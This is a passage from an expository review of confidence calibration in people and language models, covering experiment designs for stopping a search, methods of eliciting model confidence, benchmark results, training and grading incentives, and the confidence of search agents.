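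The next step is to score calibration separately for each number of tests. For any given number, people who chose when to stop should be as well calibrated as people who had no choice. If only those who chose are overconfident, the decision to stop is the likely source. They may be stopping whenever they happen to feel sure, like the doctor whose feelings varied at random. Asking them for their confidence again, without new evidence, would test that.

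When someone in the free group asks to stop, a coin toss determines whether she has to take three more tests at the experimenter's expense. Only the bet she chose before the toss counts, so she can't profit by stopping early to get free tests. The extra tests shouldn't change a Bayesian's confidence on average, but if people misread 60% tests and stop at 67%, their average confidence should drift down towards 60%.

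Keeping people in the experiment also prevents a false result. Levy-Garboua and colleagues point out that when people can leave after bad news, those who react to it most strongly tend to leave. The people who remain then seem to dismiss bad news, even if nobody does.

The extra tests also measure whether people stopped too soon. If someone is correctly 67% sure and has accepted the bet, three more tests would gain her 25 cents on average, because the results would occasionally change her mind. The tests would cost $1.65, so she was right to stop. Someone who accepts the bet after a single failed test, at 33%, would gain $2.35 from the same three tests and should have continued. The group with randomly chosen lengths can be used to detect whether people stopped too late, since it shows how well they would have done with fewer tests.

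This experiment would need many participants or many questions per person, because of 300 people following the two-threshold rule, only about 33 stop at 67% after exactly three tests, far too few to detect a gap of 7 points. A separate group should state its confidence only at the end, in case being asked at every step makes people more careful. Experimenters can use the same design on language models, which can repeat a search many times.

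The table applies the design to four cases. In the last one, people stop searching at the point that would be right if the tests were as good as they think. Their timing is wrong only because their confidence is wrong, and the record of their beliefs shows this.

The price of a test affects whether the search stopped at the right time, but not the calibration and movement results. If tests in the first case cost $10 instead of 55 cents, taking even one would be a mistake, but the scores in the middle two columns would be the same for the same sequence of tests and beliefs.

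| Case | Calibration at each search length | Movement and fall in uncertainty | Effect of changing the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate confidence, well-timed stopping:** tests are right 2/3 of the time and cost 55 cents; people stop at 67% or 11% | Claims at 67% are right 67% of the time | Both 0.065 | After a stop at 67%, three more tests add $0.25 and cost $1.65 |
| **Accurate confidence, mistimed stopping:** same tests and price; everyone stops after one test | Claims at 67% are right 67% of the time | Both 0.028 | After a failed test, three more add $2.35 and cost $1.65 |
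| **Inaccurate confidence, well-timed stopping:** tests are right 60% of the time but people read them as right 2/3 of the time; the first is free, the rest cost $10, and everyone stops after one | Claims at 67% are right 60% of the time | Both 0.028, but 0.272 against 0.250 once the truth is added | No further test is worth $10 |
| **Inaccurate confidence, mistimed stopping:** same misreading; every test costs 55 cents; people stop at 67% or 11% | Claims at 67% are right 60% of the time | 0.069 against 0.061 | Accepting the bet without any tests earns $1.38 more |

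## Testing the confidence that language models state without searching

A language model that answers without web search or any other tool has only the prompt and what it retains from training. Like the participants who received a fixed number of tests, it can't get more evidence. If it is right less often than its stated confidence implies, a rational decision to stop searching can't be the reason, because it had no way to search.

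Limited training doesn't justify the gap either. Developers decided how much text to train the model on, but a model with little information about canals should state low confidence about them. The remaining possible explanations are a wrong prior, misread evidence, an unfair test, and a stated figure that doesn't match the model's underlying probabilities. The last is a particular problem with language models because researchers can obtain several different figures from the same model for the same answer.

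### Ways of obtaining a model's confidence

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The simplest way to find out how sure the model is of its answer is to ask it for a percentage or a phrase such as "somewhat high". The reply is called *verbalised confidence*, and researchers can collect it even when a company keeps the model's internal figures private.

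A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If those probabilities are available, a researcher can use them as the measure of confidence instead. When the options are labelled A and B, she can read the probabilities of "A" and "B". In a variant called P(True), she shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true".

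She can also ask the question 20 times and count the answers. If 14 of them are "Suez", the agreement is 70%.

These figures can differ because they measure different things. The percentage a model states is generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often people are right when they express it.

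The token probability depends on everything the model has already written. Once its reasoning ends with "so the answer is Suez", the token for Suez is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the reasoning was. If r is a chain of reasoning and a is an answer, the model's overall probability of giving that answer is

P(a) = Σ P(r) × P(a | r)

The token probability read after one reasoning chain r is P(a | r), while agreement among repeated answers estimates the probability of answer a averaged over all chains. If three chains in five lead to Suez and each makes the final token 99% likely, reading the token probability after one of those chains gives 99%, and measuring agreement gives about 60%. Both figures can differ from the share of answers that are correct, because a model trained on text that repeats a mistake could give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

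*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) summarises the early research. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that verbalised confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models tuned to follow instructions. Xiong and colleagues then found that verbalised confidence tends to be too high, possibly because models imitate the way people talk.

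Newer results still differ on which method is best. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in its usual chat format. The model's expected calibration error was 0.11 with either kind of token probability and 0.41 with percentages. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that verbalised confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities in the same model and two others.

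How the researchers asked for confidence may explain much of this. Michael and colleagues had each model divide 100% among the options. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, so a model could give high confidence to all of them. Scale AI also found that changing the prompt changed the calibration of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of maths problems. A calibration score therefore depends on both the model and how it is questioned.

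### How stated confidence compares with accuracy

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time.

That 9-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. The models were overconfident about logic puzzles from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but underconfident about science trivia and reading comprehension. In another set, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. About half of these were deliberately false, so the hit rate was fixed at 52% before any model responded. Sorting question sets by difficulty also tends to produce a hard-easy effect, even when no one has made a mistake.

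The sixth set, *LifeEval*, avoids most of these problems. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the real probability from US government life tables, so luck doesn't affect the score. The question also states how close the guess has to be, so its difficulty isn't hidden.

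When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the real probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the real probability was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the wider range, but much less than the real probability did. This is some of the clearest evidence that models' stated confidence doesn't fit the information they have.

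The average hides a large difference between *reasoning models*, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and ordinary chat models:

| LifeEval | Mean stated confidence | Mean probability of being right | Expected calibration error | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.48 |

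The best possible guesses would have been right 56.8% of the time, so both groups guessed ages well. They differed mainly in how accurately they judged their guesses. The chat models also gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their reports, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. This doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because the models also differ in size, age and training.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The table shows six of the models. The fourth column is calculated from the published accuracy, and gives the Brier score a model would have earned by stating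 its average accuracy every time.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if confidence never varied | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
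| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The first three models stated higher confidence in answers that were more likely to be right, and their calibration errors were small. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident in all four categories, so language models aren't inevitably overconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better if it had stated 55% confidence every time.

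ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25%. That comparison is misleading. A perfectly calibrated model that was 67% sure of every answer would score 0.22, which is also worse than the random guesser. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, but its confidence was still informative.

The reported human score of 0.105 is close to those of the best models, but it comes from one volunteer who had a minute per question and access to the internet. The volunteer could look for evidence, so the score doesn't measure how a person would do from memory.

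### Whether longer reasoning improves calibration

A model without tools may still be able to choose how long to reason. This choice resembles a decision about when to stop searching, although further reasoning uses computation rather than outside evidence. By continuing, the model may find a mistake or a better approach. An ideal Bayesian would gain nothing from further reasoning, since she would already have worked out everything that follows from her evidence.

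A model that stops reasoning early, like a person who cuts a search short, is likely to be less accurate, so it should state lower confidence. Stopping early to save computation can be sensible, but it doesn't justify stating 90% confidence when the model is right 70% of the time.

Studies of whether longer reasoning helps have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because models tend to write more about harder questions. On two sets of difficult academic questions, *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that longer chains of reasoning generally went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, with an especially large drop in confidence for DeepSeek-R1. Human decisions show a similar pattern when people take longest over close choices, but this doesn't mean that the extra time made the answers worse.

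Researchers have to control the length of a model's reasoning to find out whether length itself affects calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as their reasoning went on, but forcing them to continue past their usual stopping point didn't reliably improve calibration further. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Its expected calibration error was 0.078 at the lowest level, 0.067 at the middle level and 0.076 at the highest. These differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

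Other researchers report that longer reasoning worsens calibration. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6 points to 21 as its reasoning budget increased from zero to 384 tokens. But the task was to predict the confidence level that experts had attached to statements about climate science, so the result shows that the model's answers moved further from the experts' ratings, not that it was wrong more often about the climate.

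*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Moving from low to high effort raised the calibration error on these questions by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. The paper concludes that deeper reasoning can reinforce a mistake, but a perfectly calibrated agent would show the same pattern on questions chosen this way.

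Suppose a test-taker answers 150 two-choice questions at 60% confidence and gets 90 right. After thinking longer, she finds a clue to each question that points to the right answer two times in three. A clue that supports her answer raises her confidence to 75%, and a clue that contradicts it makes her switch, at 57% confidence. Of her 60 wrong answers, she corrects 40. The other 20 have misleading clues, so her confidence in those answers rises from 60% to 75%. A researcher who studied only the questions she got wrong both times would conclude that thinking had made her overconfident, even though her confidence was accurate at both stages.

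*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) also argues that larger budgets can raise confidence faster than accuracy. It limits this claim to small models and problems designed to trap them, and says that the strength of the evidence varies with model size.

The effect of reasoning also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Reasoning usually worsened the calibration of a measure based on token probabilities, but it improved the calibration of a measure based on agreement among repeated answers in all 16 comparisons. We would expect this if each chain of reasoning makes its own conclusion look certain, while different chains still disagree on hard questions.

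Researchers can lose that advantage if they stop sampling too soon. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) describes some systems that stop once the answers so far agree. Suppose a model answers "Suez" 70% of the time and "Panama" the rest. Its first three answers will agree 37% of the time, and a researcher who stopped there and recorded 100% confidence would make the same mistake as the parent who averaged the students' percentages. The paper also examines systems that discard reasoning with low token confidence. On the problems it studies, much of what these systems detect is the length of the reasoning, since shorter chains are more often correct.

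### When one model gives all the answers

When one model answers hundreds of questions, the "population" is that model's answers. This has an advantage over pooling answers from many people, because overconfident and underconfident individuals can't cancel each other out. But all the answers come from the same training, so a single misconception can cause many errors.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems (10.3%). If the stated chances were correct and the outcomes independent, the probability of nine or fewer successes would be about 1 in 10²⁴.

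That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the outcomes probably weren't independent. According to the study, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible simplification of a problem for a full proof. If the correlation between any two outcomes were just 0.1, the 87 results would carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The chance of such a poor result would then be far greater than 1 in 10²⁴, though still well below 1%. The model was almost certainly overconfident about this kind of problem, but we can't conclude from this study that it would be equally overconfident in another field.

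The model's stated confidence was still useful for choosing between problems. It solved about 5% of the problems where its confidence was between 50% and 59%, and three of the eight where it was between 80% and 89%.

Repeating the same questions does little to solve this problem. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on ConfidenceBench varied by only 0.3 percentage points between runs, but that only shows how consistently it answers those 200 questions. If the questions were a random sample from a larger set, the choice of questions alone would typically move its accuracy by about 3.5 points. Adding more models also helps less than it seems to if they were trained on much of the same text. As with people, the best remedy is to test many topics chosen without regard to how well models do on them.

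### Questions chosen because models fail

Some of the best-known calibration figures come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of very hard academic questions selected in the opposite way. According to Scale Labs' page on the benchmark, a question could go to human review only if several leading models failed it or, if it was multiple choice, did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter, and the final set has 2,500 questions.

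The models used as filters had low accuracy partly because most of their answers were selected for being wrong. They would look overconfident unless they had somehow stated almost no confidence in those answers.

The filter can also make newer models look overconfident. Suppose a new model is 80% sure of each of its answers to 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. An older model gets 300 of the questions wrong, and the researcher keeps only those. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the new model would get about 80% of the 300 right. But if 150 of the new model's 200 errors are among those 300, it gets 50% right. It then looks overconfident by 30 percentage points, although it was perfectly calibrated on the original 1,000 questions.

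This is a failure of Deference, since the researcher knows that other models have failed these questions and the model being tested may not have that information. The model can still be partly at fault, because many of the questions look very difficult, which is a reason to lower its confidence. Scale AI found that OpenAI's reasoning models state lower confidence on these questions than on easier maths problems. It would be fairer to tell each model how the questions were selected before asking for its confidence.

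The published scores use the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and hit rate before averaging them and then takes the square root. In the table, the last column shows the error of an imaginary model that has the same accuracy but states 90% confidence every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Published calibration error | Error if it always stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
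| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 86 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3% | 79 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 54 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 49 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 44 |

The more accurate models have much lower calibration errors, but higher accuracy alone could explain most of the difference. Still, some models seem to judge their answers better than others. GPT-5.4 Pro has a much lower error than Gemini 3.1 Pro at nearly the same accuracy, and another model on the leaderboard has an error of only 20 at 46.5% accuracy.

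Faulty questions add to the apparent overconfidence, because a model that gives the right answer loses credit if the answer key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised Humanity's Last Exam. On the full set, the revisions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 40% to 48% and reduced its calibration error from 56 to 49. On the revised questions alone, the error fell from 74 to 45. That is still large, so faulty questions explain only part of the apparent overconfidence.

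### Models that rate themselves

People can overrate themselves in ways other than being too sure of individual answers, and researchers have looked for similar patterns in models. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how they behaved in a series of choices. Their self-ratings averaged 77.5% and their altruistic choices 65.6%. The gap of about 12 points suggests overestimation only if the questionnaire and the choices can be put on the same scale, and a self-rating of 77.5% is not a prediction that 77.5% of choices will be altruistic.

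*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) adapts Moore and Healy's work on overplacement. It prompts a model to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and compares the confidence the model states in each role with the confidence it states when answering as itself. Because one model plays every role, the comparison tests how the model portrays other people, not how it ranks against them.

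A model can also score its own work and that of other models. *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (2026) tested this on assessments of business risk. Models whose work received low scores from the others tended to rate themselves too generously, while GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet rated themselves below the other models' consensus. The paper compares this with the finding that unskilled people overrate themselves, but sorting models by the scores they received would create some of this pattern by itself. How much a model appears to overrate or underrate itself also depends on whose ratings are used for comparison. GPT-5.1 rated its own work 0.33 points below the other models' ratings but only 0.01 below the human experts', because most models marked more generously than the experts did.

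*Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a model may score its own work higher simply because the other models' work is worse, so researchers need an independent measure of quality to detect self-favouring. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) used the results of real experiments as that measure. Five leading models proposed research ideas and predicted how much each idea, their own or another model's, would change a score. On average, a model was only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about its own ideas than the other models were (95% interval −0.06 to +0.08). This is good evidence against a large self-favouring bias, at least in research forecasts.

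Benoît and Dubra's limits apply when members of a group state where they rank within that group, so they can't be used with any of these designs. If 20 models each state a 95% chance of beating the median person on a trivia quiz, they could all be right, because the median depends on people's scores, not the models'. Asking one model 1,000 times to rank itself doesn't create a population either.

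To test for overplacement, a researcher could tell 20 models who their rivals are and ask each for its probability of finishing in the top half on a particular exam. In a rational population, these probabilities should average about 50%. An average of 70% would suggest overplacement, though the models might just have a wrong prior. For example, a model trained before its strongest rivals existed would have little information about them and might reasonably expect weaker competition. Giving every model its rivals' past scores would reduce this problem, just as telling people their rank removed most of the overplacement in Cheung and Johnstone's experiment.

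With only 20 related models, the average could still miss 50% by chance. It may be easier to have one model predict whether it will finish in the top half on each of many different exams. The researcher could then use an ordinary calibration test.

### How training and grading reward confident answers

Developers usually build a chat model by training a *base model* to predict text, then tuning it to follow instructions and give responses that people prefer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions, to compare six models before and after tuning. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised the expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points. In one of the worst cases, the error of Google's Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

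These figures use token probabilities, and a rise in their calibration error needn't mean that tuning gave the model worse information. Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and B has a 40% chance. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will be right 52% of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 60% of the time. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the probability of "A" towards 100%, even when the evidence supports only 60%. After such training, the token probability measures how often the model will choose an answer, and is no longer a good guide to whether the answer is right.

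This doesn't explain why models also state too much confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that *reward models*, the programs that score responses during tuning, often gave confident responses higher scores whether or not they were correct. A model tuned on those scores would learn to sound sure, much as Burks and colleagues think people learn to exaggerate when listeners reward it.

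Tuned models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's part of a conversation or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's part, by about 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with phrases. Presenting the model's answer as the user's could therefore be an easy way to improve calibration.

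But the researchers tested all four options for every question, so three quarters of the answers they attributed to the model were wrong, and the model might never have chosen many of them. A person who saw a note in her own handwriting could reasonably assume she had some reason for writing it, and if researchers had forged the note, her trust in it would look like overconfidence. To show that models give too much weight to their own answers, researchers would need to repeat the comparison using only answers the models had actually given.

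Grading can also encourage guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that SWE-bench, an influential test of programming ability, gives the same mark to a wrong solution as to a response that admits uncertainty. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, answering raises a model's expected score even when it has only a 5% chance of being right. If each wrong answer lost three points, answering would raise the expected score only when that chance was above 75%.

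A grading rule that rewards guessing doesn't by itself reward overstated confidence, since a model can give its best guess and add that it is only 5% sure. But most grading schemes give it no credit for adding this. Scoring calibration would reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, but wouldn't discourage it from guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that a model that always gave false answers and stated 0% confidence in them would have a calibration error of zero.

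## Testing the confidence of language models that search for evidence

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) test language models on questions that take several facts to answer. One question is whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. A model with a search tool could look up the religion (Islam), then the first convert (Ali), then the arbitrator Ali appointed (Abu Musa Ashaari). After each search, it reads the results and judges whether they are enough. It then either searches again or gives an answer, and it can state how likely that answer is to be right.

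A model that works in this loop is a *search agent*. Unlike a model without tools, it can stop gathering evidence too soon. If it stops after finding Ali, it has seen nothing about an arbitrator, so it should state low confidence in its answer.

### Confidence with and without web search

Search usually makes a model more accurate, so the model should be more confident after using it. In *Look It Up*, Kale (2025) asked four models 783 factual questions that they could in principle answer from memory, first without web search and then with up to two searches. In the latest version of the experiment, from August 2026, search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41.4% to 74.7%. Kale reports that search also inflated the models' confidence and made their calibration worse.

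Overconfidence may not be the whole reason. GPT-5 got about 91% of the questions right with search, so it could have been at most 9 points overconfident on average. If its calibration error was larger than that, it must have stated too little confidence in some of its answers.

When search was available, GPT-5-mini got 94% of questions right if it didn't search, 86% if it searched once and 65% if it searched twice. The model probably searched more on harder questions, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that searching did harm. To measure the effect of a second search, an experimenter would have to decide at random which questions get one.

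Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, conclude that web search makes models severely overconfident. Their main comparison used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. It answered questions from memory, then with a search tool, and then after *reinforcement learning*, training that rewarded it for finding correct answers. The researchers looked only at questions it got wrong all three times. On one question set, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after training.

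The opposite happened with a tool for running code. Confidence in wrong answers to one set of maths problems fell from 97% to 87%. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the tools differ because broken code often produces an error message, whereas a search engine returns results even when they are irrelevant. A model may then take getting any results as a sign that it has found the answer.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't measure calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated agent becomes surer of some wrong answers when it finds misleading evidence. With search, the model's accuracy on the whole question set rose from 15.5% to 43.1%. If it was about as sure of its other answers, search reduced its overconfidence from about 72 points to 52. On a second set, accuracy rose only from 18.7% to 27.4%, and overconfidence by the same estimate was 67 points before search and 69 after.

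The trained model's response to a better search engine is stronger evidence of a problem. On a third set of questions, it got 34.8% right when it searched an old copy of Wikipedia, with an expected calibration error of 0.61, and 76.2% right when it searched the live web, with an error of 0.21. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, the model's average stated confidence was about 96% in the first case and 97% or 98% in the second, so its confidence barely changed while its accuracy more than doubled. By the same estimate, two other Qwen models stated more confidence with the better search engine.

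Xuan and colleagues also tried rewarding calibration during training. A simple reward gives one point for a right answer, then subtracts the answer's Brier score. Under this rule, an agent can avoid any loss by giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Training Qwen2.5-3B this way cut its calibration error on the first question set from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%. For an answer with stated confidence q, the researchers prefer to pay

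1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) if it is right, and −β₂q² if it is wrong

so that any right answer earns more than any wrong one. Suppose both weights are 1 and an agent honestly states 20% confidence in an answer. It earns 0.24 on average, compared with 0.04 under the simple reward, so it has a stronger incentive to try. With the new reward, accuracy was 45.5%, but the calibration error fell only to 0.30.

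The effect of search also depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of agents that forecast events, found that search consistently helped with economics and sports, but often made no difference or made the forecasts worse on politics, science and technology. It also cites earlier work in which search improved calibration on general questions.

### Answering too early or too late

Researchers have to examine the search itself to find out whether agents stop at sensible points. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) analysed 28,493 searches by six agents built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each set of search results was sufficient and whether it was clear. Results that met both criteria counted as good evidence, those that met one as partial, and those that met neither as poor.

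Shao and colleagues assume that an ideal agent answers when its evidence is good and never before. For each search, their error score is

error = Σ P(E = k) × |P(answer | E = k) − ideal(k)|

where k is the level of evidence, and ideal(k) is 1 for good evidence and 0 otherwise. They also count how often agents answered without ever finding good evidence, and how often they found it but never answered:

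| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Never answered despite good evidence | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Original model with examples in its prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% | 0.309 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% | 0.305 |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% | 0.302 |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 0.319 |

The last four agents were trained with reinforcement learning, and all of them answered prematurely less often than the original model. Search-R1 was the most cautious and often failed to answer at all.

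The trained agents became more likely to answer as their evidence improved. With good evidence, ASearcher answered on about 19% of turns and Search-R1 on 8.5%. These rates look low partly because a search usually has several turns but only one answer. As a group, the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence.

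Shao and colleagues call an early answer overconfident, but they didn't ask the agents how confident they were. An agent that answers without evidence and states 8% confidence could be perfectly calibrated, while one that waits for good evidence and states 95% confidence would be overconfident by more than 60 percentage points.

The ratings are also flawed for questions with several steps, because GPT-4.1-mini compared each set of results with the query that produced it, not with the original question. If an agent searches for the most common religion in Southeast Asia and finds a clear answer, it counts as having "good evidence", even though it has found nothing about the arbitrator yet. Continuing to search would then count against it.

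In one example, an agent had to name the winner of the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It read that Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, but kept searching to clarify which series the question meant before answering "Jack Dee". Channel 5 didn't start showing the programme until 2011, so the agent had good reason to check and should have checked more carefully. Shao and colleagues, however, consider the extra searches unnecessary and the answer correct.

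The ideal rule also leaves out the effort of searching. If good evidence doesn't exist, an agent that follows the rule will never answer. At some point, it would do better to give its best guess and say how unsure it is.

### Matching confidence to the evidence in hand

Li and colleagues define an *evidence state* as a question together with the evidence a model has at that moment. They measure how often the model answers correctly from each state, so they don't need to label evidence as good or bad. For each question, they prepared several states, ranging from very little evidence to all of it. The model answered ten times from each state, and they used the share of correct answers to estimate p\*(x), the model's chance of answering correctly from state x.

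They then ask for two things from the model's confidence, c(x). On average, it should match the chance of success:

E[p\*(x) | c(x) = c] = c

When the evidence on a question changes, confidence should also change by as much as the chance of success:

c(x′) − c(x) ≈ p\*(x′) − p\*(x)

Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time with one document and 80% with two. If its stated confidence is 50% in both cases, its average confidence is right, but it can't use that figure to decide whether to look for the second document.

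A rational agent can fail the second condition. Like the test-taker who couldn't tell reliable hints from unreliable ones, it may be unable to tell that its chances differ between two states. But in the arbitrator question, a model can see whether any of its documents shows whom Ali appointed.

Li and colleagues' training method, *SuffiCE*, asks a model whether it has enough information to answer correctly. The model can reply "A" to answer now or "S" to seek more evidence. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to "A", as a share of the probability of either reply. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

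L(x) = −p̂(x) log c(x) − (1 − p̂(x)) log(1 − c(x))

where p̂(x) is the share of the ten answers that were right. This loss is lowest on average when c(x) equals the true chance of success. The model sees only the question and the evidence, and has to work out for itself what is missing.

The researchers tested four models on hospital admissions, medical exam cases and questions like the arbitrator one. SuffiCE gave the best Brier score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On the exam cases, it reduced Qwen3.5-9B's score from 0.268 to 0.107. But rescaling the untrained figures reduced it to 0.134, so most of the improvement came from correcting confidence that was generally too high. The untrained figures are also a weak baseline, because they measure the model's inclination to answer, which can differ from its chance of being right.

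Training had a larger effect on whether confidence depended on the right evidence. When a three-step question was missing only its last document, the success rate was 6%, while confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. The untrained model's confidence rose with each extra document, even when it still couldn't answer.

One of the exam cases describes a newborn with a blocked bowel. The correct diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, and only a biopsy can confirm it:

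| Evidence | Right answers out of ten | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
| History and physical examination | 4 | 99% | 47% |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

After training, the model recognised that the biopsy was decisive, but it was still 30 points too confident when it had only the history.

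Before training, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident on all three kinds of question, while Kimi K2.6 and the larger Qwen3.8-27B were underconfident on all three. Training on one kind of question didn't always help with another. Training Qwen3.5-9B on exam cases worsened its Brier score on hospital admissions from 0.124 to 0.167, although training it on admissions improved its score on exam cases.

The largest Qwen model also learned to predict Kimi K2.6's success at least as well as Kimi K2.6 predicted its own. Much of the skill therefore seems to come from judging the evidence, which doesn't require a model to have special knowledge of its own abilities.

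### Whether confidence makes a model hold back

Better confidence improves an agent's search only if it affects the decision to stop. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested a related decision, whether to answer a question or abstain, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*.

In the first of four phases, GPT-4o answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. The researchers measured its confidence from token probabilities, rescaled using a separate set of questions. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right.

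The model's confidence in the first phase predicted when it would abstain in the second. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain, and 10 points more confidence made it about 12 points less likely to abstain. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to establish cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity researchers can edit. They used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to that activity as the model runs. They found the pattern by comparing questions where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with questions where its preference was weak. Adding the pattern at full strength reduced abstention to 7%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. They attribute about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to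 the answers, and 26% to a change in how the model used its confidence.

The experiment shows that this pattern affects abstention, but it is less clear that the pattern represents confidence. The researchers chose it partly by how strongly the model favoured the abstention option, so adding it might make the model less likely to choose that option without changing its confidence. Their measure of the shift in confidence also includes the probability of that option, which helps determine whether the model abstains. A pattern taken from the first phase, when the model couldn't abstain, would provide a cleaner test.

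In the fourth phase, models received instructions to answer only if their confidence exceeded a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

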